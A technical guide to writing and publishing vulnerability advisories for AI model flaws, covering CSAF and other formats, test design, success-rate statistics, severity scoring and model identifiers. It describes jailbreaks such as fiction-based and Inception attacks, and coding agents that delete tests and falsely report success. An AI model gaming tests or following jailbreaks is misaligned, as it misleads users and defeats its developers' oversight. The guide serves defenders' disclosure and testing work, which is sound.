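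Version ranges don't help much either. The draft discourages them even for software, because a range cannot identify an exact product, and a range only works if somebody can compute whether a given version falls inside it. "All fine-tunes of Northfield 2" does not meet that condition, so a publisher has to list the descendants one by one, using hashes, package addresses or other identifiers to specify each one exactly.

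Product groups reduce some of the repetition. A group has an ID, an optional description and at least two products. A publisher could put forty quantized copies in a group described as "4-bit copies of Northfield 2" and attach one note or one remedy to all forty. But the product status lists accept only individual product IDs, so the publisher still has to enter all forty there. Any copy uploaded after the advisory is published will be missing from both the group and the lists.

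CSAF can also describe combinations of products, which suits adapters. The draft's own example is a Cisco program that may be vulnerable only when installed on Windows. It lists the program and Windows separately, links them and gives the combination a third ID, to which the publisher can then assign a status. An adapter and its base model can be handled in the same way:

1. List the base model and the adapter as two products.
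2. Link the adapter to the base with the relationship `installed_with`.
3. Give the combination its own ID and a name such as "Northfield 2 with the Harbor legal adapter".
4. Assign a status to the combination, since that is what people run and test.

The same method works for a model behind a safety filter, which may behave differently from the model alone.

The draft has five relationships between products. One product can be installed on or with another, or it can be a default, optional or external component of another. None of them means "derived from". A fine-tune has no separate base model inside it that can be replaced, so if an advisory listed the base model as a default component, a program might recommend swapping in a repaired one, as it would with a software library.

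Lineage therefore has to go somewhere else. The simplest place is a note attached to the descendant, which people can read but programs cannot reliably interpret. A better option is the field for links to a product's SBOM. If the descendant's maker publishes an AIBOM that includes the model's lineage, the advisory can link to it there, and a program that can interpret both files can trace the lineage.

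### The vulnerabilities section

Each entry in the vulnerabilities section should cover one flaw class. If two kinds of trick prompt bring out the same flaw but need different tests or remedies, two entries are clearer. CERT/CC had good reason to separate the two routes to Time Bandit, since the direct route worked without an account and the search route required the user to log in. In CSAF, such information can go in a note titled "Preconditions", but CERT/CC put it in the general summary.

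Separate entries also need separate identifiers. On the web page for the 2025 note, the two jailbreaks are listed as VU#667211.1 and VU#667211.2, but both entries in the CSAF file have the identifier VU#667211. If Mistral later published a VEX statement that it had fixed VU#667211, a program could not determine which jailbreak the statement referred to.

Another optional field classifies the underlying weakness with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalog of weakness types. In 2024, MITRE added CWE-1427 for applications that build prompts in which the model cannot distinguish the developer's instructions from a user's input. This entry fits many prompt injections, but not an agent that lies about its test results, because the prompt contains nothing malicious to separate out. Publishers should use the latest version of the catalog, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced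 version 5.0 on October 28. If no entry fits, leaving the field empty is better than choosing a misleading entry such as "improper input validation".

Severity is harder to express. The format accepts CVSS scores, which measure damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. The draft also has a simple scale from "none" to "critical", but it defines "critical" as letting attackers fully compromise a system or read sensitive data. A jailbreak that produces working instructions for a weapon does neither, so it might rank as "low", below a bug that crashes a web server. Unless the flaw also gives access to data or tools, the publisher should leave out the CVSS score, use its own scale in the document section and describe the possible harm in the "impact" category of the `threats` field.

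No standard field holds an attack success rate. In version 2.0 the number has to go in a note, preferably one attached to the product the publisher tested. People can compare "200 of 500 attempts succeeded" for one release with "10 of 500" for the next, but a program cannot.

The product status lists reduce such numbers to a yes or no. A product can't be in both the "affected" and "fixed" groups for the same flaw, and the second release, at 2%, has to go in one of them. The `recommended` list is a useful exception. OASIS Open describes it as the versions that the vendor recommends for fixing the flaw, but allows it to include affected products. A developer can therefore list the 2% release as both affected and recommended, so that customers learn that they should upgrade and that the upgrade won't eliminate the behavior. If the release were listed as "fixed", they would learn only that they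 should upgrade.

Several other fields are designed for flaws that an attacker exploits. They record when someone first exploited the flaw and how mature the known attacks are. One of the listed reasons for "not affected" is also that an adversary cannot control the vulnerable code. For a deceptive tendency, the publisher should leave the exploitation fields empty and describe in a note the ordinary tasks in which the behavior appears.

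The field that would have helped CERT/CC most is `involvements`, which records a publisher's dealings with the other parties. Its possible values include `contact_attempted` for a vendor that the publisher tried to reach, `open` for one that has acknowledged the report and `disputed` for one that rejects it entirely. This separates two questions that CERT/CC's file runs together, whether a product has the flaw and what its vendor has said about it. In the 2.1 draft, part of the Inception entry could look like this, with shortened product IDs:

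```json
"product_status": {
  "known_affected": ["ChatGPT", "Claude", "Copilot", "DeepSeek",
                     "Gemini", "Grok", "MetaAI", "Mistral"]
},
"involvements": [
  {
    "party": "vendor",
    "status": "contact_attempted",
    "date": "2025-03-06T00:00:00Z",
    "product_ids": ["ChatGPT", "Claude", "Gemini", "Mistral"],
    "summary": "No statement received"
  },
  {
    "party": "vendor",
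    "status": "open",
    "date": "2025-03-27T00:00:00Z",
    "product_ids": ["DeepSeek"],
    "summary": "DeepSeek considers this a traditional jailbreak"
  }
]
```

The four products in the first `involvements` entry belong to different companies, but they share an entry because `party` holds only the word "vendor" and the draft does not allow two entries with the same party and date. Meta and X, which CERT/CC notified later, would get their own entries. The value `disputed` would be wrong for DeepSeek, because the draft reserves it for a party that rejects the whole report. A complete file would also need a product tree and advice for users.

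### What version 2.1 would change

The 2.1 draft makes four changes that matter for behavioral flaws. The simplest is a new product status, `unknown`, for a product that nobody is investigating and whose status may never be settled. Version 2.0 has only "under investigation", which implies that an answer will follow, and a coordinator can't promise that for a vendor that doesn't reply. The new status also suits descendant models that the publisher knows about but doesn't plan to test. It doesn't satisfy the VEX profile by itself, so a VEX file still needs at least one product with one of the four usual statuses.

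The second change is a way to extend the format. CSAF otherwise forbids extra fields so that every program can read every file. The draft allows extensions in set places, including the whole document, a single product, a single flaw and the list of severity metrics. OASIS Open intends the last of these for metrics that CSAF doesn't yet support, and attack success rate is one of them. An extension for it could record the number of attempts, the number of successes and the name of the test for a particular product. Another extension, attached to a descendant, could record its parents and how its maker derived it from them.

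Each extension has to point to a published definition of its fields and include a rating of its own importance. A program that doesn't support an extension must warn its user if the extension is marked "critical", should warn if it is "high value", and may warn if it is "informational". A success rate would normally be "high value" rather than "critical", since a reader can act on the status without it.

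Anyone can devise an experimental extension, but OASIS Open advises against using experimental extensions in production. For regular use, the designer has to document the extension publicly and register it with the CSAF committee. A shared extension for attack success rates would therefore be much more useful than a separate one from each developer, and it would be worth agreeing on it before the first large developer publishes its own. No extension should carry information that changes whether a product is affected, because some programs will skip the extension.

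The third change replaces the links between pairs of products with product paths, which can join several products in order. The agenda for OASIS's *TC meeting 2026-02-25* (2026) presents this as better support for cloud applications. It also suits AI systems, in which an adapter may run with a base model inside an application on a platform. One path can describe the whole arrangement and give it a single ID. The paths use the five relationships described above, so they still cannot express that one model descends from another.

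The fourth change is a register of identifier systems. In version 2.0, a publisher types the name of its system as free text. CERT/CC's entry reads "CERT/CC V Identifier " with a space at the end, so an exact text comparison would not match it to the same name without the space. Registered names prevent such mismatches. Publishers can still use an unregistered system, and a full validator will only flag it. An organization that expects to issue many identifiers for behavioral flaws should register its system.

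None of this was final when the draft came out. In *Motion for the Extensions proposal in pull-request #1165*, Hagen (2026) asked the committee on February 27 to accept the extensions, and another member raised a concern on March 4. Schmidt (2026) proposed the product paths on February 28 in *Motion for the Product Path proposal in #1323*. The public review of this second committee draft ran until April 7, 2026 (OASIS, 2026). A committee draft must pass further stages before it can become an OASIS standard, and its fields can change along the way. Publishers should check the current stage before they use any of the new fields, and write in 2.0 if 2.1 isn't final or their readers' tools don't support it. The draft includes rules for converting 2.0 files to 2.1, so the work would not be wasted.

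### OpenVEX, CycloneDX, OSV and AVID

CSAF is a lot of work for someone who maintains one small fine-tune and wants to report that it has the base model's flaw. Four other formats are lighter or serve a different purpose.

OpenVEX carries VEX statements and little else. An author can list several names for the same flaw. The maker of a fine-tune could write a complete statement in about twenty lines, but everything specific to the behavior, such as the success rate or the test, has to go in free text.

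CycloneDX is a bill-of-materials format that can also list vulnerabilities, and it is the best of the four at describing models. Its component type for machine-learning models can include a model card with performance figures and confidence intervals. A component's "pedigree" can list its ancestors, descendants and variants, the relationship CSAF lacks. A vulnerability entry can include steps to reproduce the flaw. An author could use these fields to record that a model is a fine-tune of Northfield 2 and that a jailbreak succeeded in 40% of attempts against it.

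CycloneDX has drawbacks too. A pedigree is only a description, and there is no rule a program can use to work out what an ancestor's flaw means for its descendants. CycloneDX's status terms also differ from VEX's. For example, it uses "exploitable" instead of "affected", but "exploitable" is an odd word for an agent that misleads its user without anyone exploiting it. Authors can add their own named properties for anything else, but a program that doesn't support a property will usually ignore it, as with an unfamiliar extension in CSAF.

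Dependency scanners search databases that use the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format. An OSV record lists the affected packages with their versions or version ranges, and it can also give a range as a series of commits, the saved changes in a project's history. This could work for published weights, because Hugging Face stores each model in a repository with such a history. A record could mark the commit that introduced the flawed weights and the one that replaced them. A fine-tune usually has its own repository and history, so it would need its own entry. OSV also has no "not affected" status, so a model's absence from a record could mean that it passed a test or that nobody tested it.

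AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, publishes records of failures in AI systems. Of the four formats, only AVID's was designed for such failures from the start. A record describes the problem, names the developer, the deployer and the model, dataset or system involved, and can include measurement results. It classifies the risk under security, ethics or performance, so a harmful answer doesn't have to be classified as a data breach. But it doesn't give a product's status or a fixed version, so a program can use the record to identify a model in which someone observed a problem, but not to determine whether the next release still has it.

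| Format | Product status | Descent | Measured behavior | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVEX | The four VEX statuses | No field | Free text | Free text, required for "affected" |
| CycloneDX | Six states of its own, including "exploitable" and "not affected" | Ancestors, descendants and variants | Figures in the model card, steps to reproduce | Recommendation, workaround and a standard response such as "update" |
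| OSV | Affected versions only | No field, though records can link to each other | Free text or fields of the database's own | The version or commit with the fix |
| AVID | None | No field | Metrics with results | No dedicated field |

An AVID record would be the best way to describe the Inception jailbreak, and an OpenVEX file would be the most concise way to state that DeepSeek's service was affected. OSV would be a poor choice, because none of the eight entries is a package with version numbers that a scanner could check. CycloneDX would be most useful to a company that had built a product on one of these services and already published a bill of materials for that product.

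### Choosing a format

A developer that publishes model weights should use CSAF with the Security Advisory profile. CSAF is the only format here that combines a full description, the status of many products, the publisher's identity and a revision history in one file. The developer should list its own releases in the product tree, along with any descendants whose status it knows, and put success rates in notes until a registered extension for them exists. The same profile suits a developer that offers a model only as a hosted service, though its product tree will be much shorter.

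The maker of a fine-tune, an adapter or a quantized copy can usually publish a VEX statement that uses the original advisory's identifier instead of describing the flaw again. OpenVEX is the easiest option for an individual or a small project. If the maker already publishes an AIBOM in CycloneDX, the statement should go there, next to the model's pedigree. A company with many such models may prefer CSAF's VEX profile, so that its customers can use one tool for everything.

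A coordinator should use CSAF and list products as affected based on its own tests, or on the reporter's tests if it trusts them. In CSAF 2.0, it can use a note to record which vendors have not replied. It should list a product as "not affected" only when somebody has claimed that the product lacks the flaw. A vendor that only objects to the word "vulnerability" has not made that claim. If the coordinator's software can't produce a CSAF file that matches its web page, it should publish no CSAF file rather than one that lists an affected product as safe.

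An independent researcher can reasonably start with an AVID record, particularly for a deceptive or biased tendency that involves no attacker. If people need to act on the finding, the researcher can also publish a CSAF advisory as a "discoverer", covering only the models they tested. Databases that supply dependency scanners can then convert the parts about published weights into OSV, if each affected model has an exact version or commit. The OSV records should link to the original advisory, because the conversion will lose the "not affected" statuses.

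## Describing the behavior so that others can test for it

Developers who fine-tune a model have to build their test for a behavioral flaw from the advisory's description, so the description must be exact enough that two people working independently would count the same answers as failures.

### Defining a flaw class

A complete definition states the policy or expectation that the behavior violates, the condition that triggers the behavior, the observable result, and the similar cases outside the class. The table defines three invented flaws this way in models from Northfield, the developer in the earlier examples.

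| | Jailbreak through fiction | Sabotaged tests | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy or expectation | Northfield's usage policy forbids help with making weapons | Users expect a coding agent not to disable the checks on its own work | Users expect factual answers not to depend on their opinions |
| Trigger | The request is a line for a character in a story | The agent can edit the tests and cannot get one of them to pass | The user states a wrong answer before asking |
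| Observable result | The answer contains steps that a reader could follow outside the story | The agent deletes or weakens the test and reports success | The model agrees, although it answers correctly when the user gives no opinion |
| Outside the class | Stories that mention a weapon without usable steps, and requests disguised by encoding | Failures that the agent admits, and tests that the user asked it to remove | Errors that the model makes either way, and praise for the user's writing |
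| Too narrow | One prompt | One deleted test in one project | One wrong date in one conversation |
| Too broad | "Northfield 2 is open to jailbreaks" | "The agent is deceptive" | "The model is a flatterer" |

If Northfield described the jailbreak as a single prompt, it could quickly block that prompt with a text filter and announce a fix, but an attacker would then rename the characters and get the same answer. If Northfield defined the jailbreak broadly, it could never close the advisory, and testers who chose different attacks would get success rates that weren't comparable.

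The line between one class and another is not always clear. AVID's *Database* separates reports, which cover one concrete occurrence, from vulnerabilities, which cover a recurring failure. Its 2026 list has more than sixty jailbreak reports, most named after a tactic. "Story Teller", "Screenplay Deception" and "Show Character Role-Playing" have separate numbers, though all three seem to rely on fiction. AVID is concentrating on individual reports for now and has not yet published new vulnerability records, so an advisory author has to group the reports.

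One way to check a definition is to give it to someone who hasn't seen the original prompts and ask them to write new ones. If the new prompts succeed about as often as the originals, the definition probably captures what makes the prompts work. If the originals succeed 23% of the time and the new ones 2%, the definition leaves out whatever makes the originals work.

Sabotage and flattery can happen without an attacker, so their triggers are situations that arise in ordinary work. Their definitions should not mention motives, because a tester can see in the log that an agent deleted a test and reported success, but not whether it meant to deceive anyone. Testing for flattery also requires a comparison, because a model that agrees with a wrong answer may not know the right one. The tester asks each question in two separate conversations, with and without the user's opinion, and counts only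 the questions that the model gets right without the opinion.

### What a test has to state

A success rate means little without the conditions that produced it. Northfield's test of the fiction jailbreak might include these:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Northfield 2, release of September 14, 2026, with the hash of its weights |
| Access route | Published weights on the tester's own server, with no filter and no tools |
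| System prompt | None |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, at most 2,000 tokens per answer |
| Attempts | 200 different prompts, one attempt each, every one in a new conversation |
| Judge | A named release of a language model, with its instructions; it misses 10% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failed attempts |
| Threshold | "Affected" at 5% or more |

The system prompt is the text an application's developer puts before the conversation, and it can make a model much more or less cautious. Temperature sets how random the model's answers are. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt reveals little. Northfield should choose the threshold before the test so that nobody can fit it to the result.

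The access route matters most for hosted models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 runs with separate classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests about cybersecurity, so anyone who tests the hosted service measures the model and the classifiers together. Anthropic expects the classifiers to change, so the same test could give a different result a month later even though the model is the same. A report on a hosted model should therefore include the date of the test.

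Some existing records come close to this level of detail. AVID lists tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 with Garak, an open-source scanner that sends standard sets of prompts to a model. The titles give the exact model release and the name of the Garak test, which is a good start for anyone repeating it. AVID also grades its reports by the strength of their evidence. An "issue" is based on one or a few samples, an "advisory" on several incidents, a "measurement" on data and a metric, and a "detection" on a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical. Listing a model as "affected" because its success rate is above a threshold would therefore require a "detection" in AVID's terms. AVID uses "advisory" for a weaker grade of evidence rather than for a notice to users.

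### Reading a success rate

Suppose that 46 of Northfield's 200 attempts succeed, a rate of 23%. Another 200 prompts from the same class would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a measured rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

```
(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
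```

For 46 successes in 200 attempts, this gives an interval of about 18% to 29%, which is entirely above the 5% threshold, so Northfield can list the model as affected. If only 10 attempts had succeeded, the interval would run from about 3% to 9%, and Northfield would need more attempts to decide. Even if none had succeeded, the true rate could still be slightly above zero.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Twenty prompts tried ten times each also make 200 attempts, but if some prompts nearly always work and the rest never do, the test has in effect sampled only twenty cases. With n = 20, the same 23% has an interval of about 10% to 45%. An author should report the number of different prompts as well as the number of attempts and, when attempts are limited, should try more prompts rather than repeat each one more often.

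Attackers can keep trying until something works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A threshold of 5% may therefore be far too lenient for weapon instructions. Real attempts are rarely independent. A useless prompt may fail a hundred times, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. An advisory can avoid assuming independence by reporting a direct measurement, such as the share of forbidden requests for which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

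For a flaw with no attacker, readers need to know how often the situation arises. An agent that sabotages a test in 1% of the tasks where it gets stuck will do so about 100 times in 10,000 such tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports rates both for attacks and for flaws that appear without an attacker. In its results for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, dated November 18, 2026, one attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards against chemical misuse. In a separate test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, the model cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, and only this second rate describes what an ordinary user might experience.

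The judge makes mistakes too. If Northfield's judge misses 10% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failed attempts as successes, the measured 23% corresponds to a true rate of (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 21%. The correction matters much more for a repaired release, where a measured rate of 6% would mean a true rate of about 1%, because most of the apparent successes would be the judge's errors.

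People can measure the judge's error rates by labeling a sample of the answers without seeing its verdicts. A ready-made judge may not come with reliable error rates. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, was still asking for help calibrating its evaluator and reducing errors when it released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark.

### What developers miss in the reports they receive

Many of these details never reach the people who could fix the model. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems before building FLARE-AI and found that the forms ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's Bugcrowd program, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS.

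The experts consulted came from 32 organizations. Developers among them explained that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, which can determine which laws apply. Most of the systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text. A report about "Claude" could concern any of several model families, versions and modes, reached through the website, the API or another company's product. Developers also wanted a better way to identify the session in which the flaw appeared.

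FLARE-AI is designed to collect more information without discouraging reporters. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory, and the form shows only the questions that fit the case. Optional fields hold statistical evidence and the steps to reproduce the flaw. Reporters can download the result or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The system stores nothing by default. The output is JSON or JSON-LD, a version of JSON that links each field to a published definition so that different organizations' programs can interpret it the same way. Longpre and colleagues also describe conversions to several other formats, including AVID's and CSAF.

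An advisory author can start from a FLARE-AI report but will have to add to it. In Longpre and colleagues' sample report, the version field contains "GPT-3.5-Turbo", with no dated snapshot, while the description names two other models. The report gives the prevalence as "uncommon" rather than as a rate, and the steps to reproduce the attack are a paragraph of prose. Longpre and colleagues list "exploited", "investigating" and "remediated" as statuses for VEX, none of which could mean "not affected".

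Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave for future work any flaws that spread through fine-tuning, API dependencies or shared training data. For a model with many descendants, a FLARE-AI report is therefore evidence only about the tested model, and the advisory's author has to determine whether the others share the flaw.

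### Classifying the flaw

A category helps readers find similar flaws, but most catalogs sort flaws by coding error or by attack. CWE-1427, the catalog entry for badly constructed prompts, may not fit a jailbreak, even though it seems the obvious choice. Jailbreaking may have a different root weakness, according to the guidance in Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

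Two of the 32 vulnerabilities filed under CWE-1427 also show that the label doesn't reliably describe the flaw. One, published on December 3, 2026, is a flaw in the IBM i operating system that involves an unsafe call to a software library and no prompts. IBM may have meant CWE-427, which covers programs that look for files in unsafe places. Another, in Amazon's Kiro Web, allowed an attacker to run commands in a user's development environment when the agent was running certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. The models are named only in the prose, so a reader can't learn from the CWE category or the structured list of products that the choice of model matters.

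OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes lists of the main risks in AI applications, and FLARE-AI bases its flaw categories on these lists. OWASP's list for agents includes manipulation of an agent's goals or memory. MITRE ATLAS catalogs the techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. Both suit the fiction jailbreak better than CWE does, but neither has an obvious place for an agent that sabotages tests on its own, because that involves no adversary or manipulation.

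### Scoring severity

CVSS measures damage to systems, so a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions could score 0. But a prompt that made the monitoring product REMS output its hidden system prompt scored 5.3 out of 10 in a CVE record from November 2026. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and does not consider their disclosure a cybersecurity risk.

CVSS can also miss differences between deployments. In an example from *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, an insider attack gets the same severity whether a company runs the model on its own infrastructure or someone else's.

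Several groups have proposed replacements. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework*, from a bug bounty program for AI, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10:

```
10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × quality)
```

The first three terms are the shares of the tested vendors, models and forbidden subjects for which the jailbreak works, and the fourth is the average quality of the answers. In 0din's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works for 2 of 3 subjects, and its answers average 80% quality, which gives a score of 6.95.

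This is a sensible way to rank techniques, but 40% of the score depends on how many other models have the same flaw. With 0din's caps of 5 vendors and 31 models, a jailbreak that worked perfectly on one model and failed on all others would score about 6.5. A user of that model would have little reason to care whether the jailbreak works on others. The formula also has no term for how often the jailbreak succeeds.

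Anthropic published a draft scale for cyberattacks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, in the summer of 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described it as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risks. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and the level depends on the sum of four scores:

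- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could find it

If the first score is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it.

The level can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the level would be zero. An advisory that uses this scale should therefore give the date of the assessment and all four scores. The individual scores also give testers and AI companies something specific to argue about. Gleave, in *AI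 Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reports that the companies listen to established testers but dispute the severity of what they find.

OWASP's scoring system for agents starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for ten factors that can make an agent more dangerous. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026, according to Huang (2026) in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The system could suit a prompt injection that leaks files, but it has little to adjust when a jailbreak's CVSS score is 0. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reported in November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

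The nonprofit FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. A price is easy to understand and accounts for repeated attempts, but it measures how difficult an attack is, not how much harm follows.

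None of these scales works well for flattery. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that flattery and subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation and still be severe across society. FLARE-AI now collects the two severities separately, and an advisory author can record both separately in a note.

### Publishing or withholding the prompts

Publishing the test prompts lets the maker of a fine-tune run the same test as the base model's developer, and lets outsiders check whether an announced repair works. The prompts also remain useful for later models. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

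That finding is also a reason for caution, since anyone with access to the new model could use the old prompt. The danger lasts even longer for models with published weights, because old copies stay in use. Publishing the prompts can also make the test unreliable. A developer might train a model to refuse those 200 prompts and get a success rate near zero while new prompts from the same class still worked. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

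There is less reason to keep test scenarios for sabotage and flattery secret, because an attacker could do little with them. Test developers can publish most of these scenarios and keep enough private to check whether a model has merely learned the public ones.

For jailbreaks, the best compromise is usually to issue a public and a restricted version of the advisory, which CSAF supports. The public version contains the definition, the test conditions, the results and a hash of the prompt file. The restricted version adds the prompts and the model's answers, and goes to coordinators and to the makers of descendants who agree not to pass them on. The hash lets two testers confirm that they used the same file. If the trigger is new and easy to copy, the public definition can describe it in general terms and leave the details to the restricted version, but outsiders will then find it harder to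 write their own tests.

Deciding who may see the restricted version is the difficult part. A hospital that has fine-tuned Northfield 2 can prove who it is, but the maker of a popular quantized copy may be known only by a username. Northfield could run the test for makers it can't identify and send them the success rate. It should also withhold some prompts from everyone. If a repaired fine-tune resists the shared prompts but not the withheld ones, its maker has probably trained it on the shared prompts.

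The publisher should review the restriction if the prompts leak or someone else discovers them, because once attackers have the prompts, withholding them from the makers of derived models no longer protects anyone. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients want to know whether a flaw is already public, but only the forms from CERT/CC and Google include that question.

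## Identifying the affected models

A program decides whether an advisory applies by comparing the identifiers in it with those in a company's inventory. CSAF puts these identifiers in the `product_identification_helper` field, which accepts eight kinds. OASIS Open requires each identifier to specify the product completely, so that a program can match it without reading the rest of the product tree. Package URLs and file hashes suit published weights. Generic URIs, which cover identifiers that CSAF does not otherwise support, suit hosted models. The `model_numbers` field is meant for codes like IC25T060ATCS05-0 rather than the names of AI models. It also allows wildcards, so `northfield-2*` would match Northfield 20 as well as Northfield 2.

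### Hosted models

People may know a hosted model by a product name, such as ChatGPT, or by the model ID in an application's code, but either may refer to more than one set of weights.

Some model IDs identify a snapshot, a version that stays the same, while others are aliases, which the developer can point to a different model at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the alias `gpt-realtime-mini` moved from the October 6, 2025 snapshot to the December 15 snapshot on January 13, 2026. An advisory from early January that listed only the alias would have matched the wrong model two weeks later. According to Google Cloud's *model versions*, Google's auto-updated aliases for Gemini always move to the newest stable version.

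The form of a model ID doesn't show whether it is an alias. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its IDs with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes confusion between the two as common. An advisory author has to check the developer's documentation for each model.

The documentation may omit the snapshot behind an alias or the date the alias started pointing to it. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked when `gpt-4o` had started pointing to its current snapshot. The reply listed aliases and snapshots but no dates. In another thread there, *Deprecation notice*, a commenter pointed out that a list of models due to shut down included the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the snapshot behind it, so readers couldn't tell whether the snapshot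 would shut down too. An advisory that lists only an alias likewise leaves readers unsure whether the snapshot behind it is affected.

Some aliases have no dated snapshot that an author could use instead. OpenAI released or updated `chat-latest` five times between May and October 2026, and the changelog gives no separate names for the models behind it. An author can only give a period, such as August 6 to October 7. In *Feature Request*, researchers asked OpenAI for a dated snapshot of a GPT-5 chat model so that its behavior wouldn't change after they published their results.

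The same snapshot can also have different IDs on different platforms. These are the IDs for Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Access route | Model ID |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, snapshot | `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` |
| Anthropic's API, alias | `claude-haiku-4-5` |
| Amazon Bedrock | `anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0` |
| Google Cloud | `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` |

Amazon's second service, Claude Platform on AWS, uses Anthropic's own model IDs without the Bedrock prefix, according to AWS's *Available models*. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* says that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform. If the flaw is in the weights, an advisory's author can therefore list all of a model snapshot's IDs under one product. If a filter on one platform changes the result, the author should list each platform as a separate product with its own status.

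A router makes it even harder to identify the affected model. Suppose Northfield's chat assistant sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. A tester who can't see which model answered has tested only the assistant as it was on a particular date, so the advisory should list the assistant, with that date, as the product. "Routing" can also mean choosing where a request runs, as "dynamic routing" does in Anthropic's *Models overview*.

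Anthropic warns that updates to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic can cause minor differences in behavior even under the same model ID. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models received images. It kept the model names and advised customers who use images to run their evaluations again. A success rate measured on September 24 for a jailbreak hidden in an image might no longer hold after the fix.

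Package URLs don't help with hosted models, since Package URL's *PURL TYPES* has no type for models behind an API. CSAF's generic URIs do, and each consists of a namespace and an identifier, both written as URIs. One convenient form is the tag URI, which starts with a domain name and a year and doesn't need a web page behind it:

```json
"x_generic_uris": [
  {
    "namespace": "tag:northfield.example,2026:model-ids",
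    "uri": "tag:northfield.example,2026:model-ids/northfield-2-20260914"
  }
]
```

A program will find a match only if the customer's inventory contains the same URI as the advisory. Developers should therefore publish a URI for every snapshot when they release it, before any advisory is needed.

### Published weights

A package URL, or purl, identifies a software package in one line. This one, for a Microsoft language model, is based on an example in Package URL's list:

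```
pkg:huggingface/microsoft/deberta-v3-base@559062ad13d311b87b2c455e67dcd5f1c8f65111
```

A package URL (purl) starts with the prefix `pkg:`, followed by the type, the account and the repository name. Ecma International's *Package-URL specification* puts an @ sign before the version, which for Hugging Face models is a Git commit hash that identifies one saved state of the repository. The account and repository names are case-sensitive, and the commit hash must be lowercase. CSAF also accepts a purl without a commit hash, but it covers any weights that have ever had that name.

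A commit hash can be too specific. If Northfield corrects a typo in its model card, the repository gets a new commit although the weights are the same, and a program that looks for the old commit will miss the new one. A cryptographic hash of the weight file solves this problem because it depends only on the file's contents. It also matches copies that other people have uploaded under new names. OASIS Open advises users to trust the hash if it matches and the filename doesn't.

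A file hash stops matching once the file is changed, including by quantization or conversion to another format. Hashes can also match the wrong model when a large model is split into several files. A fine-tune that left the early layers unchanged might share one of those files with its parent, so an advisory should list the hashes of all the files, and a program should not treat one match as proof that it has found the listed model.

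Some repositories contain several quantized copies of the same model. A purl can end with a # sign and the path to one file, and a hash confirms which file it is:

```json
{
  "name": "Northfield 2, 4-bit copy by Millbrook",
  "product_id": "NF2-MILLBROOK-Q4",
  "product_identification_helper": {
    "purls": [
      "pkg:huggingface/millbrook/northfield-2@7c1e0b5d92a84f36e1d07b9ac35f2e6480d19b7a#nf2-q4.gguf"
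    ],
    "hashes": [
      {
        "filename": "nf2-q4.gguf",
        "file_hashes": [
          {
            "algorithm": "sha256",
            "value": "4e1f90c2a7d35b680c9e2f71b384d6a55f27c8e091ab36d4e86d0f137b52c49e"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

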